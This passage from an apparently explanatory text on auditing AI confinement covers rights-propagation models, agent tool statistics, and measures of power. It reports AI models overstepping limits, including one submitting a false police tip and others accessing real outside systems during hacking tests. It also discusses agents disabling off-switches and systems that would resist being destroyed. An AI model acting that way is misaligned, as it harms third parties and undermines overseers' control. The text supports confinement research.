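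For example, one rule might be "in state q, on reading 1, write 0, move left and enter state p". The command checks that some subject s owns a subject s′, and that s′ has the rights "q" and "1" over itself. If so, it removes those two rights, gives s′ the right "0" over itself, and gives s the right "p" over itself. If the head moves past the last square, another command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

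At each point, the table meets the conditions of at most one command, so it can only go through the same steps as the machine. The right named after the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state and stops. A method that could determine whether a given right can appear in any system could therefore determine whether any given machine stops, and no method can do that for every machine.

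The theorem is about all possible sets of rules, but some sets are much easier to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave an algorithm for systems in which every command makes only one change. The translation above does not work in those systems because it needs several changes at once, for instance to remove the head from one square and put it on another. If no command can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite, so an algorithm could in principle check them all. But even a table with ten rows, ten columns and three kinds of right has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible versions.

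Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever do this calculation. They read it as showing that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules with this problem, and they cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the question has a computable answer. So a limit based on topology, which Miller's table calls "easy" to calculate, is easy only when the rules for changing the topology are simple enough.

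### A system whose rights can be traced

One system with simple rules is the *take-grant model*. It represents programs as points in a graph, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of these rights control how the others spread:

- If x has the right to *take* from y, it can copy any right that y has.
- If x has the right to *grant* to y, it can give y any right that x has.

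A program can also create a new program, with any rights over it, or give up rights. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a test for this model. The test is simplest when every point in the graph is an active program. A program can then obtain a right over an object if and only if another program already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two programs. One search of the graph can check this in time proportional to the graph's size.

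Surprisingly, the arrows in the chain can point in either direction. Suppose the club's scheduler can take rights from the agent, while the agent has no rights over the scheduler. It seems that rights could flow only from the agent to the scheduler. But if the two programs cooperate, the agent can get the scheduler's right to send mail:

1. The agent creates a new program, with the rights to take from it and grant to it.
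2. The scheduler takes from the agent the right to grant to the new program.
3. The scheduler grants the new program its own right to send mail.
4. The agent takes that right from the new program.

If the scheduler's code never performs steps 2 and 3, the agent won't get the right. The test therefore gives a worst case, which suits an audit of several AI agents that might collude. But it covers only permissions, and in the original example the agent can make the scheduler send mail without obtaining the right to send it. Finding such effects requires a second search, for paths of influence. Miller credits Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder with showing in 1979 that this search is practical too.

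These results mean that someone trying to confine an AI system can compute its reach only if engineers have designed the surrounding system to make that possible. In the design Miller and Shapiro favour, a program can gain access to something only if its creator supplies the access or another program that already has it passes it on. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can therefore never become connected. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The customer can safely type in financial data because the calculator has no wires connecting it to anything else. In the software version, the manufacturer supplies only code and the customer supplies every connection.

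The other extreme is an AI agent that has an open internet connection and can write and run its own programs under an employee's account. Many of the programs it can affect belong to strangers, who can change them at any time, so nobody has the graph an auditor would need to search.

### What AI agents' tools can do directly

Language-model agents get most of their permissions as tools. Many developers publish these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools created up to February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

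| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Over the 16 months of the study, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The main cause was demand for general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These made up only 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. A count of published tools would therefore have been a poor measure of what agents were getting permission to do.

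The download figures are rough because Stein could match only about a fifth of the MCP servers (the programs that offer the tools) to download records, and the study counts each recorded installation as a use of every tool on the server. Human checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether it was general-purpose. The study does not cover private tools, which companies build for their own use.

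Stein also estimated the stakes, using a US survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employers. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. Finance was an exception and had unusually many action tools. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The stakes ratings describe the occupation and may overstate what a tool can do. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

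Stein's three categories describe a tool's *direct* impact, so they classify permissions. The club's agent would have one modest action tool, for writing to a file, and the classification would not show that its text goes out to 400 people. Stein writes that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot act itself. This describes the agent's permissions, but its authority includes whatever the deceived user then does. Even a tool for reading web pages sends information out, because the site's owner receives the address that the agent requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, notes that Anthropic's page-reading tool can't fetch addresses that the model has made up, which blocks common ways of leaking data. He considers restricting the tool to an approved list of sites a much stronger protection.

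General-purpose tools are the hardest to analyse in this way. A tool that transfers one cryptocurrency adds a single link to the graph, and its risks are fairly clear. A browser adds links to every site on the web, and an agent's authority can grow when it logs in to one of them, even though its tools stay the same. Stein notes that current agent software can allow or block narrow tools in advance but leaves a person to approve many uses of general ones, which becomes laborious as the number of uses grows.

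Agents are also starting to extend the graph themselves. The share of new MCP servers showing signs that an AI system had helped to write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026. Stein expects monitoring of public tools to stop being useful if agents begin to build their own tools whenever they need them. Auditors would then face a system with commands for creating new objects, one of the features that made the general problem unsolvable.

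Regulators have begun to treat an agent's connections as a risk in their own right. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists a model's affordances as a source of systemic risk, along with its capabilities and propensities. These affordances include access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the number of users. The last two are not permissions, but they affect what a given permission can cause.

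### A tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. The report groups the cases into four categories: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind an access token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

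Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form there to report that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description.

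The agent needed only an ordinary permission, to type text into a web page and press a button. Its possible effects depended on the form's intended recipient, in this case the police. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the harm small, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone at Anthropic had checked the filter beforehand. With a less strict filter, the same output could have taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

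Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. They had not known about the tip until then, which also shows how hard it can be to learn an agent's actual effects from those it contacts.

The list of prohibitions was an instruction to the model, and the model's permissions still allowed actions on the list, so the list could not guarantee that every policy the model might follow would avoid them. In a separate case that Fortune mentions, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A browser that could not submit forms would have prevented both cases, whether or not the model followed its instructions.

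Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anyone who calculated the models' authority from the intended design would have left out every system outside the simulation. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

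In the other set, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The intended scope was that network, but the model's permissions extended to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

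After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved, and began changing its training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in tests. Those tests show that the tool handles routes Anthropic already knew about. Turning off internet access also closes undiscovered routes over the internet, provided the connection really is off.

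## Weighing outcomes by goals and stakes

Empowerment, reachable sets and authority describe what a system can change, regardless of whether anyone would mind. Other measures describe how well someone could achieve their goals, so a flood and a dark room can receive different scores even when each is one of two possible outcomes.

### The value someone could still achieve

In reinforcement learning, a goal takes the form of a *reward function* R, which gives each state a number. The *attainable utility* of a state, for a given R, is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from there if it chose the best policy for R:

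V*(s) = max over π of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

Here γ is again a discount factor. If a robot earns a reward for every step it spends at its charger, its attainable utility is high beside the charger, lower across the building, and zero once its battery is dead. The same state can have a high attainable utility for one reward function and a low one for another.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this to discourage side effects. They gave an agent a set of extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and penalized any action that changed its ability to earn them, compared with doing nothing:

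penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for Rᵢ if the agent first takes action a. Relative reachability is a special case in which each extra reward function rewards a single state and only losses count.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone, as in relative reachability, does not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Gains may also matter more than losses for confinement, because an agent that obtains an administrator's password has increased its reach without breaking anything.

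In five small grid tasks, an agent using this penalty and a perfect model of the grid avoided every side effect the researchers tested for, including disabling its off-switch. The extra reward functions were randomly generated and unrelated to crates, vases or people, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others.

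### POWER, an average over goals

If attainable utilities tend to move together, their average is a natural measure of general ability. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call it POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E averages over reward functions drawn from some distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

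Suppose a robot is in one of three places. The first is a locked cupboard it can never leave. The second is an office where it can stay or step into the corridor outside, but it must return from the corridor on the next step. The third is a room with an identical room next door, and the robot can stay in either. D gives each place an independent reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In the cupboard, the robot gets the cupboard's reward, which averages 1/2. With two rooms, it can settle in the better one, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. In the office, it can collect the better of the two rewards on its first step, but it has to return to the office on the second, and it keeps alternating. Weighting the alternate steps by γ gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

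| The robot's position | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cupboard | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Office with a corridor | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| Two rooms | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 bit |

Empowerment is the same for the last two positions at every horizon because the robot can always choose between two final states. POWER is lower for the office because the robot cannot stay in the corridor. Turner and colleagues use similar cases to argue for POWER, but acknowledge that counting whole paths could repair empowerment. Over three steps, the robot in the office has 5 possible paths and the robot with two rooms has 8.

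The ranking depends on D. If D always puts the only reward in the cupboard, the cupboard has the most POWER of the three. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Any three different rewards can be distributed among the cupboard and the two rooms in six ways. The cupboard gets the largest reward in two of these, and in the other four a far-sighted robot would do better with the two rooms. They prove more generally that if one state offers a copy of all the useful options of another, plus some more, it has more POWER than the other under at least as many rearrangements as it has less.

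This count of rearrangements doesn't show which ones developers will produce. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments. The comparison also requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other, much as one action list had to contain the other to be ranked without counting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive value because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

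### Is impact a change in the world?

Alexander Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that people judge how big a deal something is by how it changes their ability to get what they want, rather than by how much it changes the state of the world. If somebody jumbled stars that no one could ever visit, the physical change would be enormous, but it would make no difference to anyone's life. Losing one's keys moves only a few grams of metal but can ruin a day. An event must change the world physically to affect what people can get, but the size of that change is a poor guide to how much it matters to them.

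Turner also considers people who change their minds about what the world is made of. A $20,000 bonus matters just as much to someone after they learn that cars consist of molecules. If impact were a distance between descriptions of the world, a new description should change the bonus's impact.

One reader objected that an AI system would not describe the world star by star. Any useful system already has a model that leaves out irrelevant details, such as the air it displaces when it moves, so a distance between states in that model might work well enough. This defends state-based measures by moving the judgement about what matters into the choice of what to include in the state. An auditor using such a measure would also have to rely on the audited system's own model.

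Another reader pointed out that measuring impact on people seems to require detailed knowledge of human values, whereas comparing states does not. Turner replied that the theory explains why people find things important, and that a practical penalty need not use their actual values. The grid experiments with random rewards partly support this, but the agent in those experiments was preserving its own abilities, not anyone else's.

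What people can achieve also differs from what they believe they can achieve. A third reader gave the example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that preserved this person's beliefs about what they could achieve could do so by deceiving them. Turner agreed, and added that such a system might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff, since noticing it would lower the driver's expectations for the future. Turner concluded that the theory was not precise enough to use directly as a system's objective.

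The most serious difficulty for an auditor is that, as with reachability, someone has to specify whose ability counts. In simulations by Edouard Harris, agents whose final goals did not conflict still competed, on average, over the states useful for reaching those goals. So an AI system's POWER might rise because people's POWER has fallen, even if harming them is not one of the system's goals.

### The lamp and the dam again

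POWER ranks the boxes with buttons in nearly the same order as empowerment does. The table uses independent rewards between 0 and 1 for each outcome. The last column uses a scale of harm that an auditor might choose, with 1 for a dark or badly coloured room and 1,000 for a flooded village.

| The buttons control | POWER with random rewards | Worst harm, on the auditor's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
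| A lamp | 0.67 | 1 |
| A floodgate | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| A lamp with 1,000 colours | 0.999 | 1 |

The lamp and the floodgate have equal POWER because a random reward function is equally likely to assign the higher reward to a flood or to a dry village. The lamp with a thousand colours scores highest because the largest of a thousand random rewards is nearly always close to 1.

The penalty from *Conservative Agency* distinguishes a permanent flood from switching off a lamp, because the system can switch the lamp back on. With random rewards, if a far-sighted system floods the village for good, the average reward it can attain falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6. Burning out the bulb for good would cause the same loss, because the penalty takes into account that the change is permanent but not that people live in the valley.

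An auditor can make the flood count for more by choosing different reward functions, such as one that gives 1,000 points for a dry village. The floodgate then dominates the total, but only because the auditor chose that figure. None of these measures can derive the stakes from the structure of the environment, so auditors who use them should state their reward functions as openly as their horizon and choice of states.

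### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, apply the idea to people. They want AI systems to preserve human power without having to guess what each person actually wants, so they consider a whole family of goals the person might have. Each goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person's house is yellow. The person's capability for g is

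C(s, g) = 1, if s is already in g

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)], if not

where s′ is the next state, and the average assumes that the person is pursuing g. If events end without reaching g, C is 0. This makes C the discounted chance that the person would attain the goal. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If the person can attain any of k goals for certain and no others, I is log₂ k bits. The exponent gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, two certain goals and two impossible ones give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

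Unlike empowerment or POWER, individual power uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item. With 19 items, they pick the right one 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of individual power. With 100 items, they succeed only 17% of the time, and their individual power falls to 1.5 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because it depends on the best possible use of the menu.

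Heitzig and Potham combine many people's power using a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power. The parameter ξ sets how strong this priority is. With ξ = 3, if one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, no increase in the power of seven others who had 1 bit each can make up for it.

Stakes still affect the measure only through the list of goals. Suppose a household in the village can paint its house white or yellow, and the goals are "white", "yellow" and "destroyed". The list includes "destroyed" because Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal. While the floodgate stays shut, the household can have either colour, so it has 1 bit, ignoring the small discount for repainting. After a permanent flood, "destroyed" is attained and the other two goals are impossible, so the household has 0 bits. It loses 1 bit, the same amount it would have lost if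 the house had been white and the shop had run out of yellow paint.

A longer list of goals fixes this case. If the household had a hundred separate goals that required a standing house, and could attain any of them, it would lose about 6.6 bits from the flood and almost nothing from the paint shortage. Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting each goal in the sum by how likely people are to have it. Both changes require knowing what people care about.

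Protecting human power does not by itself limit an AI system's power. Heitzig and Potham describe a system that does research and shares all its findings. Its own power may still grow faster than anybody else's if it alone can understand some of them. They also expect that a system pursuing their objective would usually let people pause it but would often prevent them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

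### From attaining goals to empowerment

Individual power and empowerment are both measured in bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a large value of one implies a large value of the other, but only in one direction. The paper connects the two through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that events take. This is how much an observer who saw only the path would learn about the goal.

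Let G be the goal, ξ the path, A the person's actions and E(s) the person's empowerment. The result is a chain of inequalities:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

Reading from the left:

1. B(s) is a guaranteed minimum that one can calculate from individual power. If people usually attain their goals, and no path satisfies two goals at once, an observer can usually guess the goal by looking at which one came true. A high success rate therefore forces goal revelation to be high.
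2. I(A → ξ | s) is the information that flows from the person's actions to the path. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through actions.
3. Empowerment is the largest such flow that any way of acting could produce, so the person's actual behaviour cannot exceed it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment here over the whole path and let the person see the state before each action. The first inequality also assumes that all goals are equally likely.

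The counterexample to the reverse direction is an interface with a board of toggle switches. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and has four possible goals, one for each room. The board beside the person has seven switches, none of which affects the rooms. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. An assistant system decides which controls work.

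If the assistant enables the board and blocks the doors, the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone, which gives eight distinguishable choices at each step. That allows 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the person cannot enter any room, so every goal is out of reach. Goal revelation is also zero, because someone who keeps trying a blocked door produces the same path whichever door it is.

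If the assistant opens the doors and freezes the board, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay out of all of them. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

| The assistant enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The four doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant built to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the useless board. This is still true under the standard definition, which counts only final states instead of whole paths. The board allows 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits), while the doors allow five positions (2.3 bits). Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

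Goal revelation does not guarantee success either. Suppose an interface has one button for each of two goals, and each button works 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the same failure occurs whichever button the person pressed. An observer learns the goal in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires, each button produces the other result. Anyone who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the outcome as often as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, and the minimum B(s) falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

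These examples are designed to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments. Each had 50 states, and a person in it had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and no wires were swapped. Empowerment and goal revelation gave the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the minimum B(s) did so in 41.8%.

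This agreement is stronger than the paper's comparison with a coin flip suggests, because two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at about the 98th percentile for empowerment. One measure is therefore a fair substitute for another in ordinary environments, but it can fail badly when an environment contains options that nobody wants.

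### From human power to an AI system's reach

These results concern the power that people keep, but the mathematics applies to any agent with goals and actions, so an auditor of confinement can use the same chain of inequalities to assess how much an AI system can do. Read from right to left, the chain implies that a system with little empowerment cannot reliably attain many non-overlapping goals. A system with 1 bit of empowerment can reliably attain at most two such goals, but one of them may be flooding the village.

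In the toggle board example, the 9 bits were misleading because they overstated what the person could usefully do. But for an auditor assessing an AI system, overstating its reach is safer than understating it. The auditor also cannot dismiss the switches as useless, because that judgement relied on knowing the person's four goals, and nobody can reliably list an AI system's goals.

The model of behaviour in individual power should also depend on the purpose. Someone protecting human power should assume that people will make mistakes, because a right they cannot manage to use is worth little, whereas someone limiting an AI system should assume that it will use its options well. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent knows about. One of their environments has five possible endings, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error.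 With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three endings scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. The agent's actions and environment are the same in all three cases, so a limit based on the first score would fail as the agent learned.

### The average goal and the worst one

POWER is an average over goals, and an average can be low even when one possible outcome is a disaster. Suppose a box has 1,000 buttons, of which 999 set the colour of a lamp and one opens the floodgate, and that a flood counts as a harm of 1,000 and any colour as no harm. If the system's goal is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 outcomes, the average harm is 1. Adding 9,000 more colours lowers the average to 0.1, although the system can still open the floodgate.

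An auditor can write the two quantities as follows:

average harm = E over R of [harm when the system follows its best policy for R]

worst-case harm = max over π of E[harm when the system follows π]

The second can never be smaller than the first. It is also an attainable utility, for a single reward function that rewards the system for doing harm. The calculation therefore needs a scale of harm but no distribution over the system's possible goals. A rough scale may be enough, since people can agree that floods are worse than dark rooms even if they agree on little else about human values.

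A safety argument based on confined actions must consider the worst case, because it claims that no policy available to the system leads to serious harm. An average over goals supports that claim only if we know how likely each goal is, and developers do not choose a system's goals at random. A user or an intruder may also give the system a goal deliberately. Li and Dennis raise a similar concern about teams of AI agents in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. Training that rewards only the team's performance can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure or hostility could ruin the result for the whole team. Li and Dennis propose training teams to avoid such concentration.

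Taking the maximum over all possible policies can overstate a system's power when a secret is involved. One of those policies types the right password at the first attempt, just as one buys the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues think it would be wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. The formula above gives a sensible answer if the auditor treats the password as random, because it then fixes the system's guess before averaging over the possible passwords. This is fair only while the system has no way to find out the password, so it would not suit the agent that found its login details on a web page.

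Averaging over chance events can also hide a rare catastrophe. If a button has a 1% chance of causing the flood, its expected harm is 10, the same as ten dark rooms. An auditor who does not consider these equivalent can set a threshold for serious harm and calculate the system's highest probability of crossing it under any policy.

For many useful systems, the worst case is too severe to help compare them. Two agents with unrestricted web browsers could both, in principle, do nearly anything a person can do online, so their worst-case scores would be nearly the same. An average may help evaluators decide which agent to examine first, or estimate what a typical system will do. It is also reasonable for measuring the power of people, who have many different goals and want to remain able to choose among them.

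## Measuring the effect of small outputs on many people

The worst case for the box on the dam is easy to work out because each button has one known effect. The outputs of a search engine or a chat assistant go to millions of people, who may follow them, ignore them or pass them on. Nobody can model those reactions well enough to list the reachable states. But an experimenter can change the output for some users, leave it alone for others, and compare what the two groups do. *Performative power* is a measure designed for this kind of comparison.

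### The largest average change

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed the measure to help regulators judge how far an online platform can steer its users. The name comes from "performative" predictions, which influence the events they are about, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. The definition is

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

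where the sum runs over every person u in a population U. The other parts are:

- z(u) is what the investigator records about person u as things stand, such as the length of a driver's commute.
- F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as changes to its traffic forecasts.
- z_f(u) is what the record would show if the firm took action f.
- dist is a distance between the two records, such as the difference in minutes.
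- E is again the average over chance events.

Suppose a navigation app has 1,000 users. If it reports a jam on the bridge, 300 of them take a detour that adds 10 minutes, for an average change of 3 minutes across all users. If it reports a jam in the tunnel, 100 of them take a detour that adds 20 minutes, for an average of 2 minutes. If these are the app's only options, its performative power over commuting time is the larger average, 3 minutes.

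P is a maximum over actions, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. An investigator who tested only the false report about the tunnel would know that P is at least 2 minutes. Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per showing by 0.0048, or 21%. The search engine's power over those clicks is therefore at least 0.0048. As with estimates of empowerment, a safety auditor also needs an upper bound, which would have to cover actions that nobody has tried.

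Unlike empowerment, performative power directly measures the size of an effect. For the boxes with buttons, let U be the villagers and z(u) the depth of water in villager u's home. If the flood would leave 2 metres of water in every home, the floodgate box has a performative power of 2 metres and the lamp boxes have none. Adding colours to a lamp raises its empowerment, but a new action raises performative power only if its average effect is larger than that of every existing action.

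P also depends on what the firm is doing now. Suppose a firm can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 10, and everyone's outcome equals the setting. Its performative power is 10 if the dial is at 0, but 5 if the dial is at 5. P is always at least half the full span of outcomes, because if no action moves people more than P from where they are, no two actions can lead to outcomes more than 2P apart.

Hardt and colleagues also use P to bound what a firm can gain by steering people. A video site can predict its viewers better by learning their habits, or by steering them towards habits that are easier to predict. Steering can make the site's average prediction error at most 4LP lower than that of a model trained on past data, where L is the most that the error can change per unit of distance. A firm with no performative power therefore can't improve its predictions by steering its users.

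### Competition and outside options

A firm's performative power depends on the alternatives people have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that the economist Oskar Morgenstern recognised this in 1928, when he distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. If a second navigation app takes half of the first one's users, the first app's false reports will send fewer drivers the wrong way.

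Hardt and colleagues study the effect in a simple model of a firm that accepts or rejects people. For example, a video site might promote only videos that meet certain criteria. If promotion is worth €100 to a creator who could earn €70 elsewhere, the creator will spend at most €30 on changing a video to qualify. In the model, P is at most 2L × €30, where L is now the most that a video can change per euro spent. If the creator could earn €100 elsewhere, the site would have no performative power.

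Personalisation can increase P. A single standard mostly changes the behaviour of creators who fall just short of it, since the others either qualify already or are too far below it to try. A site that could set a separate standard for each creator could get each of them to change as much as they were willing to. Hardt and colleagues prove that this maximises P in their model. A chat assistant may have a similar advantage because it writes a different answer for each user.

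When two firms offer identical services and people always choose the better offer, the performative power of both can fall to zero. Each firm already has the lowest standard it can afford. If one raises its standard, creators move to the other instead of changing their videos. This result is extreme because real users switch less readily. It also requires the firms to act separately, since colluding firms regain the power of a monopoly. Two chat assistants built on the same model might likewise change their answers together after an update, even if they have different owners.

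An auditor therefore can't work out a system's performative power from its specification. If a system's competitors close down, it can gain reach without any change to its outputs, much as Luxembourg's vote gained influence when the Council of Ministers changed.

### Reordering search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in a prominent box. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes affect clicks, without needing access to Google's software.

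The researchers built a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google, it hid the page, picked one of seven arrangements at random, and showed the page in that arrangement. This took about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice. One arrangement left the page as it was. The others swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts or shopping boxes, or did both. The extension remembered its choice for each query, so a participant who reloaded the page saw the same arrangement. Because the choice was random, the searches in each group differed only by chance before the page appeared, so any difference in clicks beyond chance must come from the arrangement.

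Over five months from September 2023, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analysed 45,625 of them, after removing clicks from each person's first four days and from pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 42% |
| Down two places | More than 50% |
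| Down one place, with a shopping box added | 53% |
| Down one place, with adverts and a shopping box added | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of clicks fell from about 43% to about 24%, a loss of 44%, which the paper also gives. If the outcome is whether a searcher clicks the result that Google ranks first, Google's performative power is at least 0.19. The choice to swap the two results or leave them alone carries one bit, but it gives Google only about 0.03 bits of empowerment over whether any one searcher clicks that result. By that measure, Google has almost no influence over an individual, although the same swap would redirect about a fifth of all clicks if Google applied it to everyone.

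The last two rows cover only the 3.2% of searches that normally produce a shopping box. The extension never added anything to a page, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the effect of adding boxes and adverts by comparing pages that had them with pages where the extension had hidden them.

The researchers had personally contacted the 85 participants, who knew the purpose of the study and may not be typical of Google's users. The results are averages over searches, so participants who searched more often counted for more. But the Commission had found a similar effect in British data when a result moved down two places, so the estimate is probably not peculiar to this group. The extension also tested one swap on Bing, where the effect seemed even larger, but that estimate is imprecise because it comes from only about 600 searches.

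The researchers kept the changes small so that people would not notice worse results and change their habits. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week for that reason. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the short-term effect a search engine can have. They don't show how long people would keep trusting a search engine that regularly put worse results first.

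To estimate Google's power over another company's website, one also has to know how much of the site's traffic comes through Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which Google supplies 80% of a site's visitors, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. They take the 66% loss and reduce it by a fifth, because the effect is smaller for the second place. The share of the site's traffic that Google could redirect is then

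0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

If Google supplied only 8% of the visitors, the same control over its own page would affect about 3% of the site's traffic.

### One message on election day

A similar experiment measured whether people voted, a more important outcome than a click. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided adult American Facebook users who visited the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections into three groups. Two groups saw a message at the top of the page that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places and a button marked "I Voted". For one of these two groups, the message also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed the button.

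| Message | Users | Turnout compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| With friends' faces | 60,055,176 | +0.39 percentage points |
| Without faces | 611,044 | No difference |
| None | 613,096 | |

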